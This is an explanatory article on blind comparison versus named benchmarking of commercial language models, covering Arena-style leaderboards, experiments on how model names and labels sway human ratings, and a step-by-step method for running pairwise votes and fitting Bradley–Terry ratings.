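# Blind comparison and named benchmarking of commercial language models

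## What is hidden, and from whom

Buyers and researchers compare commercial language models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in two main ways. In a blind comparison, the judge does not know which model produced each output. In named benchmarking, the evaluator records which model or product produced each result, along with its version and settings. Many evaluations mix the two, and evaluators use "blind" and "anonymised" for several quite different arrangements.

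### Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were both new on the market. On the website Arena (2026), visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Its board for everyday chat rated Carbon at 1,527 and Fable 5.2 at 1,502. On the Elo scale, which such ratings use, a 25-point lead corresponds to winning roughly 54 votes in 100. A few days earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) had ranked the same two models, identified by name, in the opposite order. Carbon scored 60 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, and Fable 5.2 ranked above another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61.

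The names probably don't explain the reversal, because the tasks differed too, and Arena's own blind votes reverse when the task changes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly digest of the Arena rankings, lists Fable 5.2 ahead of Carbon by 1,824 to 1,769 on the web development board, well outside the error margins of about 15 points on each score. Mowshowitz (2026) offers a plausible reason in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*: for most everyday purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, and its advantage appears on difficult, complex or long tasks. Few such tasks come up on a board for everyday chat.

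Each result is still useful to a buyer. The chat votes show that people who ask their own questions and see only the answers slightly prefer Carbon's, which is close to what someone building a chat service wants to know. The named tests add information about the product a buyer would use and its cost. Artificial Analysis also ran models inside their makers' own coding tools, where Neon in Google's Antigravity scored 59 at $6.86 per task and Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code scored 58 at $15.47. A software team could act directly on those figures, which a vote between two unlabelled answers would not provide.

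### Who does not know the name

*Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments*, a review of drug trials, treats patients, health care providers and the people who assess outcomes as separate parties, any of whom may or may not know who received the real drug. Only 58% of the trial reports gave any detail on how the researchers had kept these parties from knowing. Saying only that a trial "used blinding" can mislead readers about who knew what. In the pilot trial behind *Feasibility of Repeated Patient-Reported Outcome Collection and Trial Design Implications*, which tested a programme for adolescents with congenital heart disease, only the statistician did not know which group each patient was in. Since the patients knew their group and were rating themselves, the researchers could not rule out that this knowledge influenced their answers.

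With language models, an evaluator can hide a name from four parties.

Blind comparisons usually hide the models' identities from the rater, the person who judges the outputs. Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations to AI laboratories, showed its raters two responses marked "Model A" and "Model B" and shuffled those labels for every conversation. GDPval, a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, also hides which work came from a machine. According to Epoch AI, a specialist in the field ranks two unlabelled documents, one by a model and one by a human expert.

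Evaluators often use another language model as the judge to save time and money. They can hide the names of the models being compared by leaving them out of the judge's prompt, but this may achieve little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judge models ranked answers to the same 200 questions with and without names. With names hidden, the judges' preference for their own answers measured 1.24 on the paper's scale. Showing the names lowered it by about 0.09, so the names did not cause most of the preference.

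Model names can also be hidden from the analyst, who decides how to handle refusals, crashed runs and odd votes before computing a score. An analyst who knows which model stands to gain can bias those decisions without noticing, and using coded labels until the rules are fixed prevents this. Evaluators seldom say whether they did so. Surge AI called its test "double-blind", but its published procedure describes only the rater as not knowing the names.

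Finally, the finished report may hide product names from its readers by using labels such as "Model C". This cannot make the judgements fairer, because the judging is already over.

Even without a label, a rater may be able to tell which model wrote a response. The drug-trial review describes a study of zinc for the common cold in which the distinctive taste revealed the treatment, and a model's habits of phrasing and layout could similarly reveal its identity.

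### Tests that the provider cannot recognise

The evaluator can also hide their identity from the provider. A tester who opens an ordinary paid account under a name the provider doesn't recognise should receive the same service as any other customer. The concern is that a provider who recognises a test could answer it with a stronger configuration than it sells, or keep the questions and train on them.

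An ordinary account deals with only the first danger. As MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out, anyone who tests a proprietary model through its owner's API, the channel by which software sends prompts to the model, gives the owner the test questions in plain text. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data. It keeps 12,000 prompts per language hidden from the public for its official test.

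*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an attempt to close that gap. Google DeepMind and four outside organisations ran a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment, where Google could not see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. Google knew that a test was under way and on which model. An evaluator using an ordinary account can hide that a test is taking place, but the company can see the prompts. MINT Research notes that Google still had to be trusted at some points because the environment ran on its own cloud.

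"Double-blind" here does not refer to whether a rater knows a model's name. Neither does "blind" in NIST (2026), where the US standards institute invites companies to submit models for testing on "blind data", meaning data the companies cannot see.

### Two meanings of "anonymised"

Arena (formerly LMArena) hides models' names until users have voted, so that the names don't influence their judgement. Users can also choose models by name and compare them, but the site leaves those votes out of the ranking because the users knew which models they were judging. The public ranking names each model and lists its maker, effort setting and cost, such as a median of $0.05 per task for Carbon and $0.24 for Fable 5.2.

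Other publishers never give the names, or give only a count. The abstract of *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, mentions five organisations and seven applications without naming them. Companies may volunteer more readily if nobody can trace a poor result to them, and a public body may not want its scores used in advertisements. The drawback for readers is that they cannot buy "Model C" or rerun the test on it.

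Whether raters see the models' names is independent of whether readers do. Raters may have known every name in a report that hides them all from readers, and a ranking that names every model may rest entirely on blind votes. An evaluator who writes only that the models "were anonymised" omits the essential details of whom the names were hidden from and until when. Some cases are harder to classify, such as the unreleased models that companies enter on Arena under code names, whose scores appear only if the model is later released publicly.

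### The model, the product and the system under test

A name alone does not identify what the evaluator tested, because a model and the products built on it can share that name. A model is the trained network that turns a prompt into a response. A product is what the customer pays for, which includes the model and its standing instructions, tools, safety filters, interface, price and usage limits. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) lists Carbon in the Gemini app, in Google Search's AI Mode, in Antigravity and in the paid API, with consumer subscriptions at $99.99 or $199.99 a month. Selected cybersecurity defenders get a specialised version, also called Carbon, with fewer guardrails.

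Such differences affect the output. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) compared what models said about their own identity on public websites and through company APIs. On the website, GPT-4o identified itself clearly. The supposedly identical API version gave confused answers, particularly when asked which version of Claude, a competitor's model, it was.

Companies sometimes deliberately test a model without the product features that normally surround it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a safety comparison in which OpenAI ran its own model and its rivals' models in the same generic harness, the software that feeds tasks to a model, gives it tools and collects its answers. To keep the comparison fair, OpenAI left out the automatic review and confirmation rules that users of its Codex and ChatGPT Work products normally have. Astra did even better with its default protections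 switched on.

The more careful term is therefore "system under test", which MLCommons defines as the complete, fixed arrangement between the arrival of a prompt and the response, including any filters, document retrieval and settings. Under this definition, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions) or the temperature (how much randomness goes into the wording) produces a different system. Scale AI found that users of its Showdown ranking placed GPT-5 at low reasoning effort above GPT-5 at medium, and medium above high, so a report that listed only "GPT-5" would have combined three distinct results. Similarly, Fable 5.2's Arena chat score is for the model at its "max" setting, while its web-development score is for the model at "xhigh".

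### Votes and correct answers

How much a name can distort a result depends on who or what scores it. In a pairwise vote, a rater chooses between two outputs for the same prompt, and only the rater's judgement settles which is better, so anything the rater knows or believes about the maker can influence the choice. A program that checks a sum or runs code to see whether it works gives the same mark whoever wrote the answer, so hiding names from it would be pointless. An evaluator with a stake in the result can still bias an automatic test through the choice of tasks, settings and number of attempts, but that bias enters before or after the marking.

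Most of the value of tests of this sort comes from naming the models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A buyer looking for help with code would want to know the software engineering scores and which model earned each one.

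Easily checked tasks are a small part of what people use models for. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give this as one reason why benchmark scores overstate real usefulness. They set models some of their institute's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and applied the standards they expect of human staff. The two leading models averaged 65%. In a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. No program can mark a graphic design against a list of right answers. Tests that are closer to real work rely more on graders' opinions, so it matters more whether the graders knew which model they were judging.

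### What goes missing with the name

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from the ChatGPT menu. Many users were furious. They found the new model stiff and robotic and wanted GPT-4o back. Because they knew which model they were talking to, it was hard to tell how much of their anger was about its writing.

Surge AI tested that with 490 paid raters and 850 conversations on personal subjects, such as venting or asking for advice. The raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Surge AI called this a clear preference, which seems too strong, because a five-point gap on 850 conversations is only about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* describes a public site that ran the same contest and told users which model they had favoured only after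 they voted. A slight majority of those who posted their results had picked GPT-5. People who post results are not a random sample, but neither test found a preference nearly as lopsided as the one in the online protest. This is the best argument for hiding names, because without the influence of loyalty, reputation and irritation with the company, the difference in the text itself may be small.

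But users were also protesting changes beyond the text. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some had lost a working routine they depended on, and others disliked the new, invisible mechanism that chose a model for each query. Surge AI's raters never used that mechanism because the company took its responses directly from the API. The blind test therefore excluded those users' fair complaint about the product, along with the model's name. A blind test in two identical chat windows also leaves out the apps, usage limits, price, and features such as the one Google is previewing in Antigravity, which lets a team of agents divide up a project.

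A survey of people who know which model they are rating cannot separate the reasons for their ratings. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports a net satisfaction score of 56.2 for Claude and 46.5 for Gemini among current and former users in August 2026. Better answers, a better app and liking for the brand may each explain some of that gap.

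Blind comparison and named benchmarking differ over whether a model's name informs or biases the people judging it, and it can do both. The name may remind a buyer that the provider's service kept failing last spring, which is useful evidence, but it may also make a rater think a paragraph is wiser because of the logo above it. Whether it is worse to lose that evidence or to allow that bias depends on who will use the model. If a shop uses a model in its own customer service, its customers will never learn who made it, so blind votes come fairly close to their situation. An office choosing an assistant for its staff is also buying the app, the tools and the monthly limits, and its staff will see the name every day, so blind votes reflect their situation less well.

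## Does a model's name change how people rate it?

What people read about a model before using it changes how they rate it, as researchers have shown by describing the same model in different ways. There is much less evidence on company names, and there seems to be no published experiment in which people rate identical answers under the names of rival providers. An evaluator deciding whether to hide "Claude" or "Gemini" from raters therefore has to reason from similar cases or run a small test.

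### Two star ratings on one model

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, tested whether energy labels steer people towards smaller, more efficient models. They asked 365 people in the UK to choose between two chatbots. Both had the invented name "GREGALE", which kept commercial brands out of the experiment. One was rated five stars out of five for performance and the other three. Participants did not know that both ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini.

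A control group of 192 people saw only the star ratings, and fewer than 5% of them chose the three-star chatbot. The treatment group of 173 also saw energy grades styled like the European Union's appliance labels, with an F for the five-star chatbot and a B for the three-star one. In this group, 68 people (39%) chose the three-star chatbot, enough to compare the users of the two chatbots.

Within the treatment group, median satisfaction was 6.00 among people who had chosen five stars and 5.33 among those who had chosen three. Median perceived quality was 5.33 and 5.00, respectively. Both differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though neither was large. The two sets of users wrote a similar number of prompts, of similar length, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference in either measure. Klesel and Messer call the result a placebo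 effect, in which people enjoyed the three-star chatbot less because they expected less of it.

Participants chose their own chatbot, which leaves another explanation open. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the energy grades, but not who used which option. Someone willing to give up two stars to save electricity may be less enthusiastic about AI in general, and might have rated any chatbot lower. The energy grades also had more effect on people with strong environmental attitudes, so users of the two options probably differed from the start. The researchers compared them only within the treatment group, which doesn't fix this problem. Anyone who picked three stars had also picked a "B" for energy, so the effect of the stars alone is unknown.

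A star rating is also more explicit than a company's name. Three stars out of five is a direct claim that a model is worse, while a name only suggests its quality, and what it suggests varies from person to person. The experiment is decent evidence that expectations can lower ratings of identical technology, but its figures don't show how large a brand effect would be.

### Real model names, assigned by chance

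*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) came closer on both counts because it used real model names and assigned them at random. Each of its 162 US participants worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT line and three from Anthropic's Claude line. Before starting, each participant read a page introducing either that model or a better or worse one from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5. The page gave the model's name, release year and knowledge cutoff, scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and a comparison with other models in the family.

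The descriptions affected participants' ratings before they used the model. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, "oversold" participants, who had read about a better model than the one they would use, gave an average rating of 5.46, while "undersold" participants gave 4.79. On a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, draft a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, but a gap remained. The descriptions influenced frequent chatbot users no less than other people.

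The remaining gap is striking because the oversold group gave higher ratings despite mostly using the weakest model. Nobody can undersell the weakest model in a family or oversell the strongest, so two-thirds of the oversold participants were using the weakest and two-thirds of the undersold participants were using the strongest. The paper's main statistical tests cover the gap before use and the size of the change, but not the gap at the end, so the initial effect is better established than its persistence.

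The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used. Whether the model had met a participant's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not. The quality scores are rough. GPT-5 assigned them, and they agreed only weakly with human markers' scores, which agreed just as weakly with one another.

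Participants also typed different things depending on what they had read. On the acronym task, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages than the undersold group and mostly gave orders, while the undersold group worked with the model more collaboratively. So when raters chat with a model instead of only reading finished answers, its name can change their prompts, and therefore the answers they get, as well as their judgement. The difference was greatest on the acronym task, the most open-ended of the three, but that task always came last, so the effect may simply have grown over the session.

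The experiment has two gaps as evidence about comparisons between companies. It presented names together with capability scores, so the effect of the name alone is unknown. The descriptions also covered only one model family, in which the version numbers suggest a ranking. Readers can guess that GPT-5 is meant to be better than GPT-3.5, but the names "GPT" and "Claude" don't suggest an order. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the reputations of specific models.

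### National origin and two kinds of trust

A label can lower one rating of a model without changing another. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, July 2026) reported an experiment with 403 US adults. Each participant debated a chatbot for three rounds, and the chatbot argued against their view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Some read that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese company. The researchers invented both names, and GPT-4o wrote every reply.

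Before the debate, people rated the "Chinese" chatbot lower on human-like trust, which includes sincerity and concern for users' well-being. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. They trusted the chatbot's ability to do its job equally under either label.

The label made no detectable difference to persuasion. On a 100-point scale, opinions moved about ten points towards the chatbot's side on average. The researchers could rule out a difference between the labels larger than 0.28 standard deviations, though not a smaller one. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes a similar result for written policy messages, which moved readers' support by 9.74 percentage points on average. Attributing the messages to an AI, a human expert or nobody made no significant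 difference.

A reader can be persuaded by an argument and still rate it poorly, but the split between the two kinds of trust suggests that the wording of a rating question matters. A name may influence raters more when they are asked which assistant seems more honest or caring than when they are asked which one did the job.

Liu and colleagues measured trust only before the debate, so they could not tell whether the doubts about the "Chinese" chatbot lasted. The chatbot was polite throughout, and neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the label might matter more in a debate about trade or Taiwan, where the chatbot's country of origin would benefit if the chatbot won.

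### The missing test of rival brands

Some researchers assume that brands matter. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of what people would pay for text from Gemini, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT, calls brand effects in this market "potent" and hides the names for that reason, but does not measure the effects. Some experiments do put one company's name on another's answers, with language models as the judges, for example *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025).

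The closest experiments with human raters swap the labels "human" and "AI". In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters chose between passages rephrased by people and by AI. They preferred the AI's version 51.2% of the time without labels, and 68.4% of the time when the labels were switched so that it appeared to be human work. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues found that people generally preferred AI answers to popular questions, but much less so once they knew where the answers came from.

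An unlabelled group can also show which label affects the ratings. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated their trust in written comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning. Average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human, 2.88 for those labelled as AI and 2.71 for those with no label. The "human" label raised trust, while the "AI" label made no significant difference. Without the unlabelled group, a reader would probably have concluded that the "AI" label lowered trust.

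These results show that a few words of attribution can substantially change human judgement. The effect is probably smaller when the labels name two AI companies, since many people feel strongly about whether a person or a machine wrote something, and fewer care which company's machine it was. This is a guess, as nobody has yet run the experiment.

The August 2025 blind-voting site for GPT-5 and GPT-4o is an imperfect substitute for a test of whether names affect ratings. According to VentureBeat, visitors could choose 5, 10 or 20 rounds. The site's anonymous creator used a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning and told both models to keep their answers short and unformatted, because otherwise people could easily tell them apart.

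The site illustrates well how to hide a model's name, but its results prove little. People with a surprising or satisfying result had more reason to post it. Individual results were also noisy, since about a third of people with no preference would pick one model or the other at least seven times in ten rounds by chance. The site had no version with the names showing, so it could not measure how much the names mattered. The instruction to be brief may also have removed some of what GPT-4o's admirers liked about it.

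More controlled evidence suggests that loyalty to a name does not fully explain their preference. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters assessed 200 replies to 50 real requests for advice and scored GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on almost every measure. Surge AI's blind test of personal conversations also tended to favor GPT-4o.

### Measuring the effect with a label swap

An evaluator can measure the effect of two particular model names on ratings with fairly little effort. The evaluator collects one answer from each of two models, A and B, for every prompt in a fixed set, then shows the same pairs of answers to two randomly assigned groups of raters. One group sees the true names, and the other sees them swapped.

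Suppose A's answers win 62% of the votes under the true names and 41% under the swapped ones. The simplest assumption is that the effects of content and name add together. A's answers then gain some number of points when they carry A's name and lose the same number when they carry B's:

content + label = 62

content − label = 41

Adding the two lines gives 103, which is twice the content score, so A's win rate based on content alone is 51.5%. Subtracting them gives 21, which is twice the label effect, so the label shifts the result by 10.5 points. A and B are nearly tied on the writing alone, and most of A's lead comes from its name.

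Some papers report the full difference instead of halving it, which can make their figures hard to compare. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment that swapped human and AI labels on literary writing. People chose the AI's text 47.8% of the time under true labels and 61.5% under swapped ones, and the paper gives the bias as the full 13.7 points. The method above gives a label effect of about 6.9 points on either side of a content score of about 54.7%.

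A third group that sees no names can test whether the effects are additive. If they are, A's answers should win about 51.5% of that group's votes. If A wins 56% instead, the true names add 6 points and the swapped names subtract 15, so a single figure can't describe the effect of names in both groups. Perhaps raters who know A's style notice it under the wrong name and distrust the whole comparison.

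Simple addition also fails in lopsided contests, because a model that already wins 95% of the time cannot gain another 10.5 points. Analysts often avoid this problem by using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. In this example, the content score hardly changes, at 51.6%, but a name effect of the same strength would raise a model that wins 90% of its votes only to about 93%.

With 400 independent votes in each group, the margin of error is about 3.4 points on both the content score and the label effect. That is small enough to clearly detect a label effect of 10.5 points, but too large to distinguish a content score of 51.5% from a tie.

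Raters also have to notice the names. Liu and colleagues tested their participants' memory of the experiment, including the chatbot's name and country, and excluded 40 people who failed. This helps measure how a label affects people who read it, but it may overstate the effect in ordinary use, where many people don't notice the name. It would help to report the result with and without those raters. Because swapping names deceives raters, evaluators should also tell them the truth afterwards, as Morabito and colleagues did in their experiment.

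### Whether expectation belongs in the score

Even if names affect ratings, evaluators can disagree about whether to remove the effect. Morabito and colleagues treat users' expectations as a source of error. They argue that any evaluation based on users' judgement should either hide the model's identity or measure those expectations and adjust for them. This seems right if the question is which model writes better answers, because a 10-point advantage that disappears when the names are swapped doesn't come from the answers.

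But if staff who see the name every day enjoy an assistant less because they think it is second-rate, their lower satisfaction is still real, and they may stop using the assistant. Klesel and Messer likewise treat their result as a problem for designers who want people to choose efficient models and still be happy with them.

People sometimes care a lot about where a model comes from. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* describes interviews with 20 Chinese AI users, 17 of whom strongly preferred Chinese tools, seldom for technical reasons. One said that a local AI felt closer to their values and was "ours". A blind test would leave out that preference, but a company choosing software for those users would be unwise to ignore it.

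There are good reasons not to give expectation too much weight, though. It can change quickly. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, part of the gap disappeared within a single session, and nobody followed the participants for the weeks or months that matter to an employer. A labelled test run just after a product launch may largely measure the effect of the advertising. Higher satisfaction also doesn't necessarily mean better work. The descriptions in that experiment changed people's ratings but left their output about the same.

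A blind test therefore measures the quality of the output, while a labelled test measures something closer to satisfaction in use, so neither can replace the other. In the worked example, a shop whose customers never see the model's name should go by the 51.5%, and could reasonably choose the cheaper model because the two are so close. An employer buying an assistant for its staff has some reason to consider the 62% as well, provided the raters resemble the staff. But choosing between two finished answers is very different from daily use, so a trial of several weeks, with the names showing, would be better evidence of whether people will be satisfied.

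If there is time for only one test and raters are judging finished text, hiding the names is usually safer. It takes almost no effort, and nobody yet knows how much a rival company's name affects ratings. If the names have to stay visible, perhaps because raters are using the real apps, the evaluator can ask raters beforehand how good they expect each product to be. Their answers will show whether they started out with a favourite, though asking won't remove the brand's influence.

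## How to run a blind comparison and score it

To run a blind comparison, an evaluator shows raters pairs of answers without naming the models, collects their votes, and turns the votes into scores. The best-known public example is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. On 22 November 2026, Arena's leaderboard for everyday chat ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. A company can use much the same procedure to compare two models with a few dozen raters.

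### Choosing prompts and settings

The evaluator starts by collecting prompts from the people who will use the model. A shop that wants a model for customer service can take a random sample of past customer questions, after removing personal details. Questions that staff make up for the test are likely to be tidier than real ones.

The mix of prompts affects the ranking because models have different strengths. Coding accounted for about 26% of prompts in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from mid-2025. On Showdown, a competing blind ranking, the share was 12.4%, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). A model that is better at code than at conversation would probably rank higher on Arena than on Showdown, even if the two sites' users had identical tastes.

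It also helps if the prompts are new to the models. LMArena says about 70% of its prompts each month are fresh, so a company can't prepare answers to them in advance. A private evaluator has similar protection as long as nobody has published the prompts.

The evaluator then fixes each model's version, system prompt, reasoning effort and temperature for the whole test. Scale AI used the default settings and treated Claude models with and without extended thinking as separate entries. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,094 without it and 1,067 with it.

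Evaluators also need to decide how to display formatting. Chat apps turn Markdown, a set of text symbols, into headings, bold type and lists. The API versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often left Markdown out, and Scale AI showed raters their plain text unchanged. Both models tended to rank lower, which is consistent with the raters' general preference for formatted answers. An evaluator choosing a model for a particular website should show raters the answers as that website would display them.

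### Pairing the models and hiding their names

For each prompt, a computer randomly decides which models answer and which answer goes on the left. Position can affect the result a good deal. Suppose being on the left adds three percentage points to an answer's win rate. A model that was always on the left would then beat an equally good model by 53 to 47. Random placement gives both models the advantage about equally often.

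A test of many models also needs a rule for dividing votes among the pairs. Scale AI favours the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty about the win rate. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* usually gives each public model about the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments. Arena then gives less weight to votes from the pairings that appear most often, which makes the ranking more representative but widens the margins of error.

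Both answers should appear at the same time, since a faster one could win votes by arriving first. Zhang's company profile *LMArena* reports that the company's coding tool, Copilot Arena, displays the two suggestions together for this reason. LMArena's search board also standardises citation formats, which might otherwise reveal the model.

A model may also state its name, especially if a user asks. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena uses a language model to look for conversations in which users tried to identify the model. Arena discards these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes, along with associated ones. In a private test, the evaluator can search the answers for company and model names and drop any pair that contains one. Counting the dropped pairs for each model is useful because a model that often names itself could lose an unrepresentative share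 of its answers. Some raters may still recognise a model from its style.

### Votes before and after the reveal

An Arena visitor types a prompt and receives answers from "Model A" and "Model B". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site then reveals the models' names. Votes cast after that don't affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

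Votes from Arena's side-by-side mode don't count either, because visitors there know which models they are comparing. They also choose the models, so someone might repeatedly compare a favourite with a weak model, or pick prompts that suit the favourite.

Earlier answers can also influence a blind vote. After the reveal, an Arena visitor can continue the chat with two new unnamed models, which both receive the previous winning answer as context. About 30% of the votes in the mid-2025 data came from these later rounds. When LMArena included them, the scores of all the Gemini models fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in later rounds when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model.

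Arena found a similar effect in 2026, when it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into blind battles. Models had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier replies, and voters favoured the answer on the left. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from most of the affected rankings. A private evaluator can avoid most of this bias by starting every comparison in a new conversation.

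Some votes should be removed before scoring. Arena limits the number of votes it counts on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes, and it excludes people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. An evaluator should set such rules before knowing which model the rules help.

Arena can't do much about who votes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data reflect people's decisions both to use the site and to vote. A company can instead assign each rater a fixed set of comparisons, follow up on missing votes, and keep the models' names secret until the whole test is over. Arena reveals the names right after each vote, which probably makes voting more fun for unpaid visitors but also gives them a chance to learn each model's habits.

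### From votes to ratings

With two models, the evaluator can simply count the votes. With many, a raw win rate is misleading because some models face stronger opponents. Arena and Showdown both use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and predicts the result of any match from the difference between two ratings. On the usual 400-point scale, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

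If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and each model has a 50% chance. If A leads by 400 points, its odds are 10 to 1, or about 91%. To go from a win rate p to a rating gap, the formula becomes:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 55% gives odds of 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22. The base-10 logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.087, and multiplying by 400 gives a gap of about 35 points. The top two models on Arena's chat board in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, were 7 points apart, which means a win rate of only 51%.

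The model can also predict the results of matches that never took place. If A beats B 60% of the time, A leads B by about 70 points. If B beats C 55% of the time, B leads C by about 35. A should therefore lead C by about 105 points and win about 65% of their matches. Arena needs these predictions because its 427 models form about 91,000 possible pairs, and many older models were retired before the newer ones appeared.

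A computer fits the ratings by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the evaluator has to choose a reference point for the scale. In its analysis of the 2025 data, LMArena set an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114, while Scale AI set Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models on data science, centres its scale on 1,500. Ratings from different sites therefore can't be compared with each other.

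A single rating per model works less well for comparing closely related models. Using Arena votes from 2024, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) estimates that the rating gap between two versions of the same model should be multiplied by about 1.37 to predict their head-to-head results. For a 35-point gap, this raises the better version's predicted win rate from 55% to about 57%. Perhaps voters notice the differences more because the two versions have so much in common.

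A buyer deciding whether to upgrade should have raters compare the old and new versions directly. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 votes, the typical error in the estimated win rate was 1.5 percentage points with direct comparisons and 3.0 points when the rate was estimated from each version's results against other models.

### How many votes to collect

The number of votes depends mostly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose A's true win rate is 55%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting that it differs from 50%, using the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. The standard calculation is:

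n = ((1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.497) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The values 0.50 and 0.497 measure the spread of individual votes at win rates of 50% and 55%, and 0.05 is the difference between those rates.

Each of the 780 votes must favour one model or the other. If 35% of all votes are ties or reject both answers, the evaluator needs about 1,200 in total. The table gives the same calculation for other win rates.

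| True win rate | Rating gap | Untied votes needed | Total votes if 35% have no winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 points | 19,600 | 30,200 |
| 55% | 35 points | 780 | 1,200 |
| 60% | 70 points | 190 | 300 |
| 70% | 147 points | 47 | 72 |

Most companies should probably not try to detect a 51% win rate. It would take about 30,000 votes, and a difference that small would rarely matter more than price or reliability.

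The calculation assumes the votes are independent. If 30 raters cast 26 votes each, their 780 votes provide less information than single votes from 780 people, because each rater has consistent tastes. The evaluator should also choose the number of votes in advance. Checking the results every day and stopping as soon as one model is significantly ahead makes a false finding much more likely.

Ties also need a scoring rule. Suppose A wins 429 votes, B wins 351, and 420 are ties, either ordinary or "both bad". Dropping the ties gives A a 55% win rate and a rating lead of 35 points. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives A 53% and a lead of about 23 points. Both methods are reasonable, but they measure different things, so a report should state which one it uses. Scale AI counts ties as half a win. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* does the same for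 ordinary ties but treats "both bad" as a separate outcome, which records that neither answer was good enough.

Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it lists a publicly available model. Even 1,000 untied votes against evenly matched opponents would leave a margin of error of about 22 points either way. In November 2026, only 27 points separated the models ranked second to fifteenth on the chat board, so a new model's exact rank could mean very little. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which is the best and worst positions consistent with the margins of error.

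### Style control

Raters often prefer longer answers with more formatting, and some models produce more of both. Style control estimates how much of a model's rating comes from these habits. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran Arena added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. In simplified form, with length as the only feature, the calculation is:

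log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c × length difference

The computer estimates the length effect, c, and the models' strengths together from the votes. It can separate the two because each model's answers vary in length. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, the computer attributes some of A's success to length rather than to A's strength.

LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of both answers. A gap of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

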